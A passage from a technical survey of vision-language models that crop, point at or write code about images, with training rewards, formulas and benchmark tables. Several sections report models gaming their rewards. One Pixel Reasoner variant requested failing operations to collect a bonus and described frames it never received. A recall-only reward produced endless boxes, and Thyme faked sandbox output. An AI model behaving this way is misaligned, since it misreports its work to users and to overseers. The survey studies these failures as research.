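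With the photograph questions alone, filtering raised the model's V* Bench score from 86.9% to 91.6% and its HR-Bench 8K score from 67.3% to 71.0%. But training only on photographs lowered its score on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, from 68.2% to 64.7%. Adding the chart and reasoning questions raised it to 70.1%.

The model's use of crops went through three phases during training. For the first 20 steps, it cropped more and more often but usually missed the target. From then until about step 45, it cropped frequently and became more accurate. After that, it made fewer crops, which still matched the target well.

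The trained model could also use an operation it had not been trained to use. When Zheng and colleagues described a rotation tool in the prompt, the model's accuracy at reading text in randomly rotated images rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

The published V* Bench score of 90.1% may be hard to reproduce, since other groups have measured lower scores for the released model. *Learning Where to Look* retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same kind of reward and the same data, and the model reached 84.8%.

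### Pixel Reasoner and the curiosity bonus

Su and colleagues first taught the model to use its operations by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. They prepared 5,500 examples that used visual operations and 2,000 that used only text. They included the text-only examples to show the model that some questions don't need a closer look.

Su and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the text of the training examples using a fixed template. GPT-4o described the whole picture, the software inserted a crop of the region known to contain the answer, and GPT-4o then described that region and answered the question. They used the template because in early attempts, when GPT-4o solved the questions freely, it sometimes made a bad crop, ignored the result and still answered correctly. A model trained on such examples could learn to ignore its crops.

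They also added deliberate mistakes. In 40% of the image examples, one or two crops of the wrong place came before the right one, and in another 30% the first crop was far too large. During training, they masked the tokens of these bad requests, so the model learned to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

The examples alone were not enough. After this stage the model scored 79.0% on V* Bench, up from 70.4%, but it had become worse at counting objects, understanding videos and reading infographics. Su and colleagues then used GRPO with this reward:

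$$r' = r + \alpha\,\max(H - q,\,0)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{op}} + \beta\,\min(N - n,\,0)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the share of rollouts for the same question that use an operation, and $n$ is the number of operations in this rollout. The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{op}}$ is 1 if the rollout uses any operation. Su and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$, $H = 0.3$ and $N = 1$.

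If one of eight rollouts crops, $q$ is 0.125, and that rollout gets a curiosity bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or about 0.09. If three of the eight crop, $q$ is above 0.3 and no rollout gets a bonus. Each operation after the first lowers the reward by 0.05.

A bonus of 0.09 can affect training as much as the reward of 1 for a correct answer, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all eight answers are wrong and one rollout earns the bonus, its advantage is +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would have. The bonus therefore matters most when the model can learn nothing from the answers alone. Questions whose rollouts all earn the same reward provide no training signal, and in one run with the bonus, their share still rose to 90%. Su and colleagues therefore also kept a store of earlier rollouts to train on again.

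With the bonus, the model used operations less and less during the first 50 training steps, then at a steady rate for about the next 150. After roughly 200 steps, its use of operations rose sharply as rollouts with operations became about as successful as those without. The finished model used operations on 79% of V* Bench questions and 58% of counting questions.

| Version of Pixel Reasoner | V* Bench | Counting | Video | Infographics |
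|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| Without the examples | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Without the curiosity bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| Without deliberate mistakes in the examples | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 |
| Full recipe | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |

The full model was on average only 2.5 points better than the version without the curiosity bonus, which had stopped using its operations altogether.

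The version without deliberate mistakes did worst because it learned to earn the bonus without benefiting from the operations. It requested operations more and more often, a growing share of them failed, and it answered from its text reasoning despite the error messages. In one published example, the model requested frames from a video, received an error message and then described what "the cropped video frames" showed. A correct answer after such a request would earn both the answer reward and the bonus.

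### Mini-o3 and longer searches

DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner usually make only one or two crops, which is too few for a picture with many similar objects. Lai and colleagues, from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, wanted their model to keep searching. When they tried reinforcement learning without examples, the model gave short answers after few turns. They attributed this to the absence of long searches in Qwen2.5-VL's earlier training.

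Lai and colleagues wrote six example searches by hand, including some with wrong turns and changes of plan. They had an existing vision-language model imitate these examples on new questions and kept about 6,000 attempts that ended in a correct answer. They then trained Mini-o3 on those attempts before starting reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning itself can discourage long searches. Lai and colleagues limited training rollouts to six turns, and at the start more than 20% of rollouts reached a limit before giving an answer. Standard GRPO gives such a rollout a reward of 0, as if the answer were wrong, so the model learns to answer early. Lai and colleagues instead multiplied the advantage by a second mask:

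$$A'_i = M_i A_i$$

The mask $M_i$ is 0 if rollout $i$ exceeds the limit on turns or context, and 1 otherwise. Suppose one of four rollouts is right, two are wrong and one runs out of turns. The unfinished rollout would normally have an advantage of −0.58, but the mask sets it to 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages that search.

When Lai and colleagues raised the limit to 32 turns at test time, 14% of the masked model's correct answers on the hard level of VisualProbe took eight or more turns, compared with 1% for a model trained without the mask. Accuracy kept rising as they increased the limit from 4 to 32. Limiting training to six turns instead of 16 cut a run from ten days to about three, with little effect on accuracy.

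Mini-o3 received no bonus for cropping. It may have kept cropping because its training questions were hard to answer from the first view, which Lai and colleagues had also made blurrier by lowering the token budget. Rollouts that crop can then earn a higher reward just by being right more often.

Lai and colleagues tested all three models in their own setup:

| Model | Examples before reinforcement learning | VisualProbe, hard | V* Bench | HR-Bench 8K |
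|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 23.9% | 75.5% | 62.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 7,500 | 28.8% | 86.3% | 66.9% |
| DeepEyes | none | 35.1% | 83.3% | 69.5% |
| Mini-o3 | about 6,000 | 48.0% | 88.2% | 73.3% |

Mini-o3's lead is largest on VisualProbe, which also supplied about half of its training questions.

Training on long example searches can also make a model worse. *PixelEyes* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a newer model, Qwen3-VL, on Mini-o3's examples lowered its score on the hard VisualProbe questions from 34.9% to 24.5%. The model kept cropping the same area, or smaller areas inside it, until it ran out of turns. Fine-tuning on a different set of examples raised the score to 50.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.7%. In this case, the choice of examples affected the score much more than reinforcement learning did.

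### Rewarding the crop itself

The recipes above give every token in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a useless crop when the model guesses the right answer, and discourages a good crop when the model misreads a sign in it.

*Learning Where to Look*, from the University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba, measures how often wrong answers come from crops that miss the evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 88.0% of V* Bench questions correctly, and about 74% of its errors came from such crops. After training with a DeepEyes-style reward, accuracy rose to 90.1%, but the number of errors from such crops fell only from about 17 to 15, and their share of all errors rose to about 79%.

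The model was also unusually uncertain when it wrote the coordinates of a crop. The researchers measured this with entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability that the next token is word $j$. Entropy is 0 when one word has probability 1, and 0.69 when two words each have probability 0.5. Entropy averaged 0.52 for coordinates, 0.23 for reasoning text and 0.006 for answers.

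The researchers' training method, Observation Policy Optimization (OPO), concentrates on these uncertain choices:

1. The model writes two rollouts up to their first crop.
2. The software finds crops whose coordinates were unusually uncertain compared with the text before them.
3. It keeps the text up to that point and has the model choose other crops, rejecting any that overlap too much with earlier ones. The model continues each version to an answer, for a total of eight rollouts per question.
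4. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-Max, receives the question, the correct answer and each crop. It rates the evidence in the crop as insufficient (−1), partial (0) or sufficient (1).
5. The software compares the ratings of crops that share the same earlier text, using the GRPO formula. The result becomes the advantage for the tokens that specify the crop. All other tokens keep the ordinary advantage based on the final answer.

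If three alternative crops receive ratings of 1, 0 and −1, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, before the software multiplies them by a constant. Training therefore reinforces a good crop even if the model misreads it.

The researchers compared OPO with a DeepEyes-style reward on the same data and base models:

| Base model | Training | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
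| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepEyes-style | 84.8% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OPO | 88.5% | 74.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | DeepEyes-style | 82.7% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | OPO | 85.9% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepEyes-style | 90.1% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OPO | 92.7% | 85.5% | 80.8% |

OPO scored higher in every comparison, most clearly for the smallest model on HR-Bench. Qwen3-VL-8B's 2.6-point lead with OPO on V* Bench amounts to five questions, and the results have no error bars. On V* Bench's questions about relative position, however, OPO scored slightly lower than the DeepEyes-style reward for both larger models.

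The smallest model scored 76.4% on HR-Bench 8K when the evidence ratings were applied only to the crop tokens, and 73.8% when they were part of the reward for the whole rollout. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from applying the ratings specifically to the crop tokens. The ratings cover only what a crop contains, so the method doesn't test whether the model uses that evidence in its answer.

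Larger models also struggle to find the evidence. The researchers inspected 50 failures on V* Bench by Qwen3-VL-32B, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Max, and in 41 of them the model had not found it. They have not yet trained models of this size with OPO.

### Scoring each step

A bad crop can affect everything that follows because it stays in the context. In one DeepEyes failure, the model correctly judged an awning to be green and zoomed in to check. Its second crop missed the awning and showed something blue, and the model changed its answer.

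A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it could in principle reject such a crop before the reasoning continues. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *What, Whether and How?* without training a new model. They used three general vision-language models, with 27 to 78 billion parameters, to supervise DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and two other small models. At each step, the small model proposed eight continuations and the larger model chose the best. With up to ten steps, one question could require 80 proposals.

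This improved most of the models by 1 to 8%, but Pixel Reasoner gained little or nothing. Part of the improvement may come from using a much larger model to choose.

To test how well the supervisors recognise errors, Zhou and colleagues had people label 12,714 steps from 1,206 rollouts. The errors include missed objects, wrong colours or positions, misunderstood questions, failed tool calls, needless steps and answers that don't follow from the reasoning. People judged about 81% of the steps correctly.

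None of the 12 models tested came close. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest accuracy, 52.4%, but it caught less than 4% of each type of error. It apparently approved almost every step, and since 52.8% of the steps were correct, approving all of them would have scored about the same. Ovis2-34B was less accurate, at 41.7%, but it caught between 42% and 68% of each type of error, so it would be more useful as a supervisor. GPT-4o caught only 5% of tool errors.

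Most of the models also tended to approve bad steps. In a separate comparison, Gemini-2.5-Flash judged 79% of correct samples accurately but only 39% of incorrect ones. It was the newest model tested, and current models may be more accurate.

### Filtering out unreliable attempts

Another way to limit the damage is to let the model answer several times and discard the attempts that look unreliable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Thinking with Images*, do this without any further training. They divide each rollout into the steps that choose crops and the final step that answers the question. For each part, they calculate a reliability score:

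$$w = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} h_i$$

The sum covers the $k$ tokens with the highest entropy $h_i$, so a score near 0 means the model was confident even at its least certain tokens. On V* Bench, 69% of the high-entropy tokens in the crop-choosing part were in the tool calls, which agrees with the finding in *Learning Where to Look* that coordinates are especially uncertain.

The method samples up to 32 rollouts. It uses the first eight to set a threshold for each part, at the level that would exclude the least reliable 40%. Later rollouts stop early if the model becomes too uncertain, and sampling ends once 90% of the answers agree. The remaining rollouts then vote, each with this weight:

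$$C = \exp\left(\frac{\max(w_{\text{answer}} - w_{\text{crop}},\,0)}{|w_{\text{answer}} + w_{\text{crop}}|\;T}\right)$$

A rollout's vote counts for more if the model became more confident after it received the crops. Suppose its confidence score rises from −1.2 while the model chooses crops to −0.9 while it answers. At a temperature $T$ of 1, which Li and colleagues used for the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL, the vote has a weight of 1.15. At a temperature of 0.1, which they used for the "Thinking" version, the weight is 4.2. A rollout whose confidence stayed the same has a weight of 1 at either temperature.

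These are the results, averaged over the two question types in each test:

| Model and test | One attempt | Ordinary majority vote | Filtered and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, V* Bench | 76.0% | 78.8% | 83.4% |
| Thinking, HR-Bench 8K | 67.2% | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| Instruct, V* Bench | 88.6% | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Instruct, HR-Bench 8K | 81.1% | 83.9% | 85.9% |

On HR-Bench 8K, ordinary voting accounts for more than half of the improvement in both models. Filtering and stopping early saved 53–61% of the tokens that 32 complete rollouts would need, but the method still uses as many tokens as 12 to 15 complete rollouts. It also relies on the model's own confidence, so it can't remove a rollout in which the model confidently crops the wrong place. Choosing a better model can help more than voting. On both tests, a single attempt by the Instruct version beat the filtered vote of the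 Thinking version.

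## Pointing at evidence with coordinates in text

Crop-and-zoom models choose where to crop by writing four coordinates as ordinary text, which software reads before it cuts the picture. A model can also write the coordinates and continue reasoning without a crop. In both cases, people or software can compare the location with the object the question is about.

### Pixels, fractions and points

A bounding box usually takes the form $[x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2]$. The first two numbers give the top left corner and the last two the bottom right, measured from the left and top edges of the image. The units differ between models. The crop tool in *VLA-Thinker* (2026), a model for controlling robots, takes coordinates in pixels. *Neos* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 on both axes, whatever the size of the image. Other models use fractions between 0 and 1. A point needs only two numbers. In *Learning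 to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), the model crops with boxes and gives its final answer as a point.

Pixel coordinates are valid only for the copy of the image they were measured on. Suppose a street sign occupies the box [6000, 2000, 6060, 2040] in an 8K photograph, and the software halves the photograph's width and height before the model receives it. The model correctly writes [3000, 1000, 3030, 1020]. If the software applies these numbers to the original file without doubling them, it crops a patch 3,000 pixels to the left of the sign and 1,000 pixels above it. The tool call runs without an error, and the model receives an image of the wrong area.

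On the scale from 0 to 1,000, the sign is at [781, 463, 789, 472] in both copies. This scale loses some precision because one unit is nearly eight pixels across in the original, so rounding can move an edge by almost four pixels.

Training data can mix the units too. Qwen2.5-VL gives coordinates in pixels, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, had to multiply every fraction in a borrowed set of examples by the image's width or height. Cropping a crop adds another source of error, because the software has to track which image a fraction refers to. If the first crop starts at pixel 5,500 and is 1,000 pixels wide, a fraction of 0.5 means pixel 6,000 of the photograph when it refers to the crop, but pixel 3,840 when it refers to the whole photograph.

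### Intersection over union

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose the model places its box for the street sign 12 pixels too far right and 8 pixels too low, at [6012, 2008, 6072, 2048]. The model's box and the correct box each cover 60 × 40 = 2,400 pixels. They share 48 × 32 = 1,536 pixels and together cover 2,400 + 2,400 − 1,536 = 3,264, so the IoU is 1,536 / 3,264 ≈ 0.47.

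IoU measures how tightly a box fits, so a crop can be useful even when its score is low. A box centred on the sign but twice as wide and twice as high would score only 0.25, although the crop would show the whole sign.

### Learning from labelled boxes

Early vision-language models were poor at locating objects in images. In *Shikra*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA-13B which quarter of a picture contained a given object. It was right 26% of the time, about as often as guessing.

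Chen and colleagues' own model, Shikra, takes an image and a question and answers in sentences. Both the question and the answer can contain coordinates. They trained Shikra by imitation, without a reward, on existing sets of labelled boxes and 5,922 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4 wrote these pairs from captions and box coordinates, without access to the pictures.

Chen and colleagues tested whether coordinates help with reasoning by training three versions of a model on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. The version that answered directly was right 88.1% of the time. The version that wrote out its reasoning first was right 80.7% of the time, and the version that included each object's centre point in its reasoning was right 94.0% of the time.

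A model can write coordinates as ordinary digits or use a special vocabulary in which each position has its own token. In one comparison, digits gave more accurate object locations on all eight test sets, by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points. But digits take more tokens per box, which adds up in crowded scenes.

*Visual CoT* (2024) turned box prediction into an intermediate step in answering a question. Its dataset pairs questions with the image region that contains the answer. A model trained on it first predicts a box, then software crops and enlarges that region, and the model answers from the crop and the original image. The method allows one crop per question and needs a labelled box for each training example. Some of the boxes are wrong, and researchers who later used part of the dataset for testing had to correct them by hand.

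More recent datasets link several boxes to one question. *VG-CoT* (2026) has 13,826 questions, with about 51,000 boxes around objects and 4,800 around text. Most of the text boxes are very small. *Watch Wider and Think Deeper* (2026) adds written reasoning and descriptions of the regions.

### Rewards that ignore where the box is

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write boxes without any labels. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, used just 20 questions with pictures and answers. The model receives an image and a question, writes reasoning that contains boxes, reviews it in a second passage and then answers. It never receives a crop. The reward has three parts:

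- **Format:** 0.5 for each correctly marked passage of reasoning, and 0.5 for at least one valid box.
- **Count:** 0.5 on counting questions if the number of boxes equals the number of objects.
- **Answer:** 1 if GPT-4o judges the answer correct, plus up to 0.1 for similar wording.

The boxes became more accurate although no part of the reward depends on where they are. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with accuracy in per cent followed by IoU:

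| Method | Spatial relations (VSR) | Counting (TallyQA) | Multi-step questions (GQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.5 / none | 40.8 / none | 55.4 / none |
| Prompt to reason with boxes | 37.5 / 0.122 | 33.2 / 0.113 | 39.5 / 0.269 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.7 / 0.216 | 44.5 / 0.284 | 64.6 / 0.475 |
| GRIT | 72.9 / 0.325 | 47.8 / 0.447 | 62.8 / 0.485 |

The 20 training questions came from the first two datasets. On GQA, which the model had not trained on, supervised fine-tuning on the same examples gave slightly better answers than GRIT. When Fan and colleagues trained with up to 7,000 questions, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets improved only a little.

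In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a model called ViGoRL to tie each step of its reasoning to a point in the image. Given an image and a question, it writes a series of thoughts, each with an $(x, y)$ location, and then its answer. The reward depends on a correct answer and valid formatting, including valid coordinates, but not on whether each point is on the right object.

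Sarch and colleagues first trained ViGoRL on about 30,000 chains of reasoning from the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They generated the chains with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different continuations and returns more often to those that led to correct answers. Some chains include a wrong start and a correction.

On SAT-2, a test of spatial reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter version rose from 46.1% to 62.9%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 50.0%. The points explain only part of this lead, because the same training method without them scored 58.7%. With points, the model also examined an average of 3.5 places per question, compared with 1.7 without them. People judged 72.8% of its points to be on the region the text described.

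### Rewarding accurate boxes

Wang and colleagues rewarded the location itself. Their model, TreeVGR, takes an image and a question and writes boxes within its reasoning, again without receiving crops. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned from 35,000 worked examples, some with a deliberately wrong box and a remark that it seemed wrong. Reinforcement learning then used 37,000 questions with labelled boxes. Besides rewards for the answer and the format, each rollout earned:

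$$R_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\max_i \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_k) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_k)\right)$$

Here $b_k$ is one of $M$ correct boxes and $\hat b_i$ is one of the model's $N$ boxes. The first term, recall, is high if every correct box overlaps closely with one of the model's boxes. The second, precision, is high if every box from the model overlaps closely with a correct one. Suppose there are two correct boxes and the model writes three. One overlaps the first correct box by 0.8, another overlaps the second by 0.6, and the third overlaps neither. Recall is then 0.7, precision is 0.47 and the reward is 0.58.

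To test the model, Wang and colleagues made TreeBench, a set of 405 multiple-choice questions about crowded photographs, with a labelled box for every object needed. The objects cover 3% of the picture on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 54.8% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 54.1%. Training TreeVGR with different parts of the reward gave these results:

| Training | TreeBench accuracy | TreeBench mean IoU | V* Bench accuracy |
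|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 37.0% | not measured | 71.2% |
| Worked examples only | 39.0% | 0.23 | 76.4% |
| Reward for answer and format | 38.0% | 0.27 | 87.9% |
| With precision added | 45.4% | 0.21 | 89.5% |
| With recall added | 0.0% | 0.78 | 0.0% |
| With both added | 50.4% | 0.44 | 91.1% |

When the box reward measures only recall, an extra box can never lower it. The model learned to list boxes endlessly and never reached an answer, so it had the highest IoU but an accuracy of zero. The full box reward added 12 points on TreeBench but only three on V* Bench. Many of TreeVGR's training questions came from the V* training data, and Wang and colleagues credit those questions with most of the improvement seen without the box reward.

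### Coordinates with and without a crop

Writing the box [6012, 2008, 6072, 2048] takes about 20 tokens if each digit and punctuation mark is one token, while a crop of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels takes 1,600. A model that only writes coordinates also doesn't have to wait for software to crop the image. Shao and colleagues, who trained a model to request crops without receiving them, measured 29 to 46% less time per question at about the same accuracy.

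Without a crop, coordinates can only help the model use the visual tokens it already has. Fan and colleagues found some evidence that coordinates do help. When they deleted the boxes from GRIT's reasoning and let the model continue, its attention to the image was lower as it generated the text that followed.

Sarch and colleagues trained one version of ViGoRL with points alone and another that also receives a fixed-size crop around each point it selects. The version with crops earned a small bonus for choosing points at least ten pixels apart. On V* Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 74.2% before training, 79.1% with points alone and 81.2% with crops, though the last two results are within each other's margin of error. Letting the model choose the crop's size by writing a box gave the same score of 81.2%.

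Sarch and colleagues found that crops raised accuracy on screenshots of professional software from 31.1% to 32.3%. The gain doubled to 2.4 points when they shrank the screenshots first, as we would expect if the crops restored lost detail.

In a test of larger models, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, used 1,200 questions about diagrams, 3D scenes and real-world pictures. The models either reasoned in text, also wrote image operations with coordinates, or wrote the operations and received the edited pictures. The operations included highlighting and drawing lines as well as cropping. Accuracy in per cent was:

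| Model | Text only | Operations written | Edited pictures returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 |

Only o3 did better with the returned pictures than with written operations alone. Yan and colleagues prompted the models to follow this procedure but didn't train them for it, and many of the questions don't depend on small details. We can therefore learn little from the results about what a trained model gains from enlarging a distant sign.

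### Coordinates as numbers

Digits are an awkward way to learn distances because ordinary training on text scores each token separately and ignores how far the written number is from the correct one. If the correct edge is at 500, a model that writes 499 gets all three digits wrong but misses by only one pixel, while a model that writes 900 gets one digit wrong and misses by 400.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Images as Continuous Actions*, therefore gave the model four additional outputs that produce the coordinates directly as numbers. In supervised training, the penalty grows with the distance from the correct box. In reinforcement learning, a fifth output sets how widely the attempts should vary, and the software draws each box at random around the predicted one:

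$$b = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ contains the four predicted coordinates, $\sigma$ is the spread and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The 2014 recurrent attention model sampled its glimpses in much the same way, but with a fixed spread. GRPO can use the probability of the sampled box just as it uses the probability of a word. At test time, the software crops at $\mu$ without noise.

With the *Visual CoT* training data, this method raised the mean IoU from 0.47 to as much as 0.60, and V* Bench accuracy from 78.5% to 82.2%. With the DeepEyes recipe and several crops allowed, it raised V* Bench accuracy from 90.1% to 91.6% (three more correct answers) and HR-Bench 8K accuracy from 72.7% to 73.8%. *ConFoThinking* (2026) also avoids written coordinates, but does so by producing a heatmap and cropping where it is strongest.

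### When the box and the answer disagree

Better boxes improve answers, but many errors remain. When Wang and colleagues put the correct boxes into the prompt as text, TreeBench scores rose from 37.0% to 43.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 54.8% to 58.3% for o3 and from 54.1% to 61.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. All three models still got at least 39% of the questions wrong.

Some of these questions ask for a direction from the viewpoint of a person in the picture. A box gives the person's position but not which way they are facing. o3 and TreeVGR both answered only 22.4% of such questions correctly. Across TreeBench, a higher IoU was associated with correct answers on questions about what an object looks like, but the association was much weaker on questions that required further reasoning.

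The reasoning can also go wrong after the model has found the objects. In one GRIT example, the model listed seven boxes for seven zebras but wrote that there were six, then reviewed the boxes and said they were accurate. In a TreeVGR example about which hand strap on a bus was nearest to a girl's head, the model listed boxes for the straps but never compared their distances.

A model can also give a right answer with a wrong box, because it still has the whole image and may use evidence from elsewhere or guess. When Wang and colleagues covered every target object, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 31.8% of TreeBench questions correctly, compared with 37.0% on the original pictures. Most questions have about four options, so guessing accounts for much of the 31.8%, and a covered area may still show where an object was.

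The experiments with TreeVGR's reward show the same mismatch in training. Adding only the precision term raised TreeBench accuracy from 38.0% to 45.4%, while the mean IoU fell from 0.27 to 0.21. The model trained this way often boxed only some of the objects a question was about.

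## Writing and running image-processing code

A crop command cuts out the part of an image inside a bounding box. This doesn't help much if a street sign is upside down or in deep shadow, or if the question is how wide the sign is. A model that writes Python can also rotate the image, raise its contrast, separate light pixels from dark ones, measure distances, draw lines and plot graphs, or combine several of these in one run. Software runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep faulty code from damaging the computer, and returns whatever the code prints or displays.

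ViperGPT and Visual Sketchpad also wrote Python, but their programs mostly called specialist vision models that researchers had chosen in advance. The newer systems rely mainly on general software libraries, as o3 did when solving a maze and Gemini 3 Flash does when inspecting a picture.

### A short example

Suppose a user uploads an upside-down photograph of a blue street sign and asks how much of the sign is under snow. The run below is invented, but it follows the conventions that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *PyVision*. The photograph is already loaded as `image_clue_0`, `print` returns text and `plt.show` returns a picture. The model first writes:

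```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

upright = image_clue_0.rotate(180)
sign = upright.crop((900, 520, 1050, 620))
gray = np.array(sign.convert("L"))
plt.imshow(sign)
plt.show()
```

The run stops at the line that defines `gray`, because the code never imported the numerical library NumPy. The model receives no picture, only the message `NameError: name 'np' is not defined`. The sandbox keeps variables between runs, so `sign` still exists, and the model repeats only the lines that failed or never ran:

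```python
import numpy as np

gray = np.array(sign.convert("L"))
plt.imshow(sign)
plt.show()
```

Now the software returns an upright picture of the sign with snow along the top. The model goes on to measure the snow:

```python
snow = gray > 200
print(snow.mean())
```

The array `gray` holds the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The first line marks every pixel brighter than 200, and the second prints their share of the crop. The output is 0.41, so the model answers 41%.

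If the sign has white letters, that answer is wrong, because the code counted the letters as snow. The code marked 6,150 of the crop's 150 × 100 = 15,000 pixels. If 1,650 of those belong to letters, the snow covers 4,500 pixels, or 30%. The model could have noticed the mistake by displaying `snow` as an image, in which the letters would be visible.

### Prompting strong models to write their own tools

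PyVision needs no training. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 a prompt that explained the sandbox and encouraged them to use it, then grouped the models' code by similarity. On V\* Bench, more than 83% of the operations were crops. On medical images the models often raised the contrast, on satellite images they more often separated objects from the background, and on mathematics questions they mostly did calculations.

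In one puzzle, the model had to count nested squares. Its code traced the edges in the picture and found ten outlines. The model reasoned that each square has an inner and an outer edge, printed the lengths of the outlines to check, and correctly answered five.

Zhao and colleagues compared each model with and without PyVision. The results are in per cent correct:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | with PyVision | Claude Sonnet 4 | with PyVision |
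|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench (small details) | 68.1 | 75.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| VLMs are Blind, short version (simple shapes) | 67.1 | 69.7 | 48.1 | 79.2 |
| VisualPuzzles (logic) | 44.9 | 47.4 | 42.7 | 51.0 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 69.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 76.2 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 71.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 |

They conclude that code amplifies what a model is already good at, since GPT-4.1 was better at finding details and gained more on V\* Bench. The results for simple shapes don't fit this explanation, because Claude started 19 points behind GPT-4.1 and finished well ahead. A likelier explanation is that a program can trace and count clean shapes without much help from the model's vision. In a photograph, the model still has to decide where to crop, and Claude gained almost nothing on V\* Bench even though it wrote code for every question.

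### Thyme

Smaller models have more trouble writing working code. *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write such code with about 500,000 examples, selected or built from more than four million existing ones. About 100,000 of the 500,000 are easy questions with direct answers, included to teach the model when not to write code. Others use code to crop or rotate the image, raise its contrast or do calculations.

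A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote most of the image-processing examples. The researchers discarded code that failed in the sandbox, had the larger model check whether each result served its purpose, and then had people review the rest. For many crops and all rotations, they had to supply the correct box or angle. Without the angle, existing models could not turn most of the pictures upright.

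Training on all of this text at once lowered accuracy on V\* Bench from 76.4% to 72.7%. The model had learned to write the sandbox's output itself instead of waiting for it. Zhang and colleagues then masked the output during training, and accuracy rose to 78.5%. They also trained only on the last round of most multi-round examples, because otherwise the model learned to make a mistake first and then correct it. Calculations were a small part of the data, so the model rarely wrote any until the researchers trained it on them separately at the end.

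The next stage, reinforcement learning, depends on varied attempts, but variety is risky in code. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how much a model's choices vary:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of choosing token $j$ and $z_j$ is the score the model gives it. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. One wrong token can stop a program from running. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance of breaking the code, only 13% of programs will work.

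Zhang and colleagues report that most of the code in their training attempts was invalid at the ordinary sampling temperature, which taught the model to avoid code. They therefore used a temperature of 1 for reasoning text and 0 for code. The drawback is that two attempts that begin with the same text will crop the same place, because the crop coordinates are part of the code. *Learning Where to Look* instead deliberately varies uncertain coordinates.

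A reward for code that runs did not help much. The model used code for trivial sums or wrote blocks that contained only comments. Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer worked better. Both extra rewards applied only if the answer was right. CodeV, a later method, instead scores the evidence in the code's output.

After both stages, Thyme scored 82.2% on V\* Bench. Its gains on the perception questions of MME-RealWorld were largest where the base model had been weakest:

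| Kind of picture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| Diagrams and tables | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Aerial and satellite views | 45.4% | 53.9% |
| Surveillance | 38.8% | 49.3% |
| Driving | 22.7% | 37.5% |

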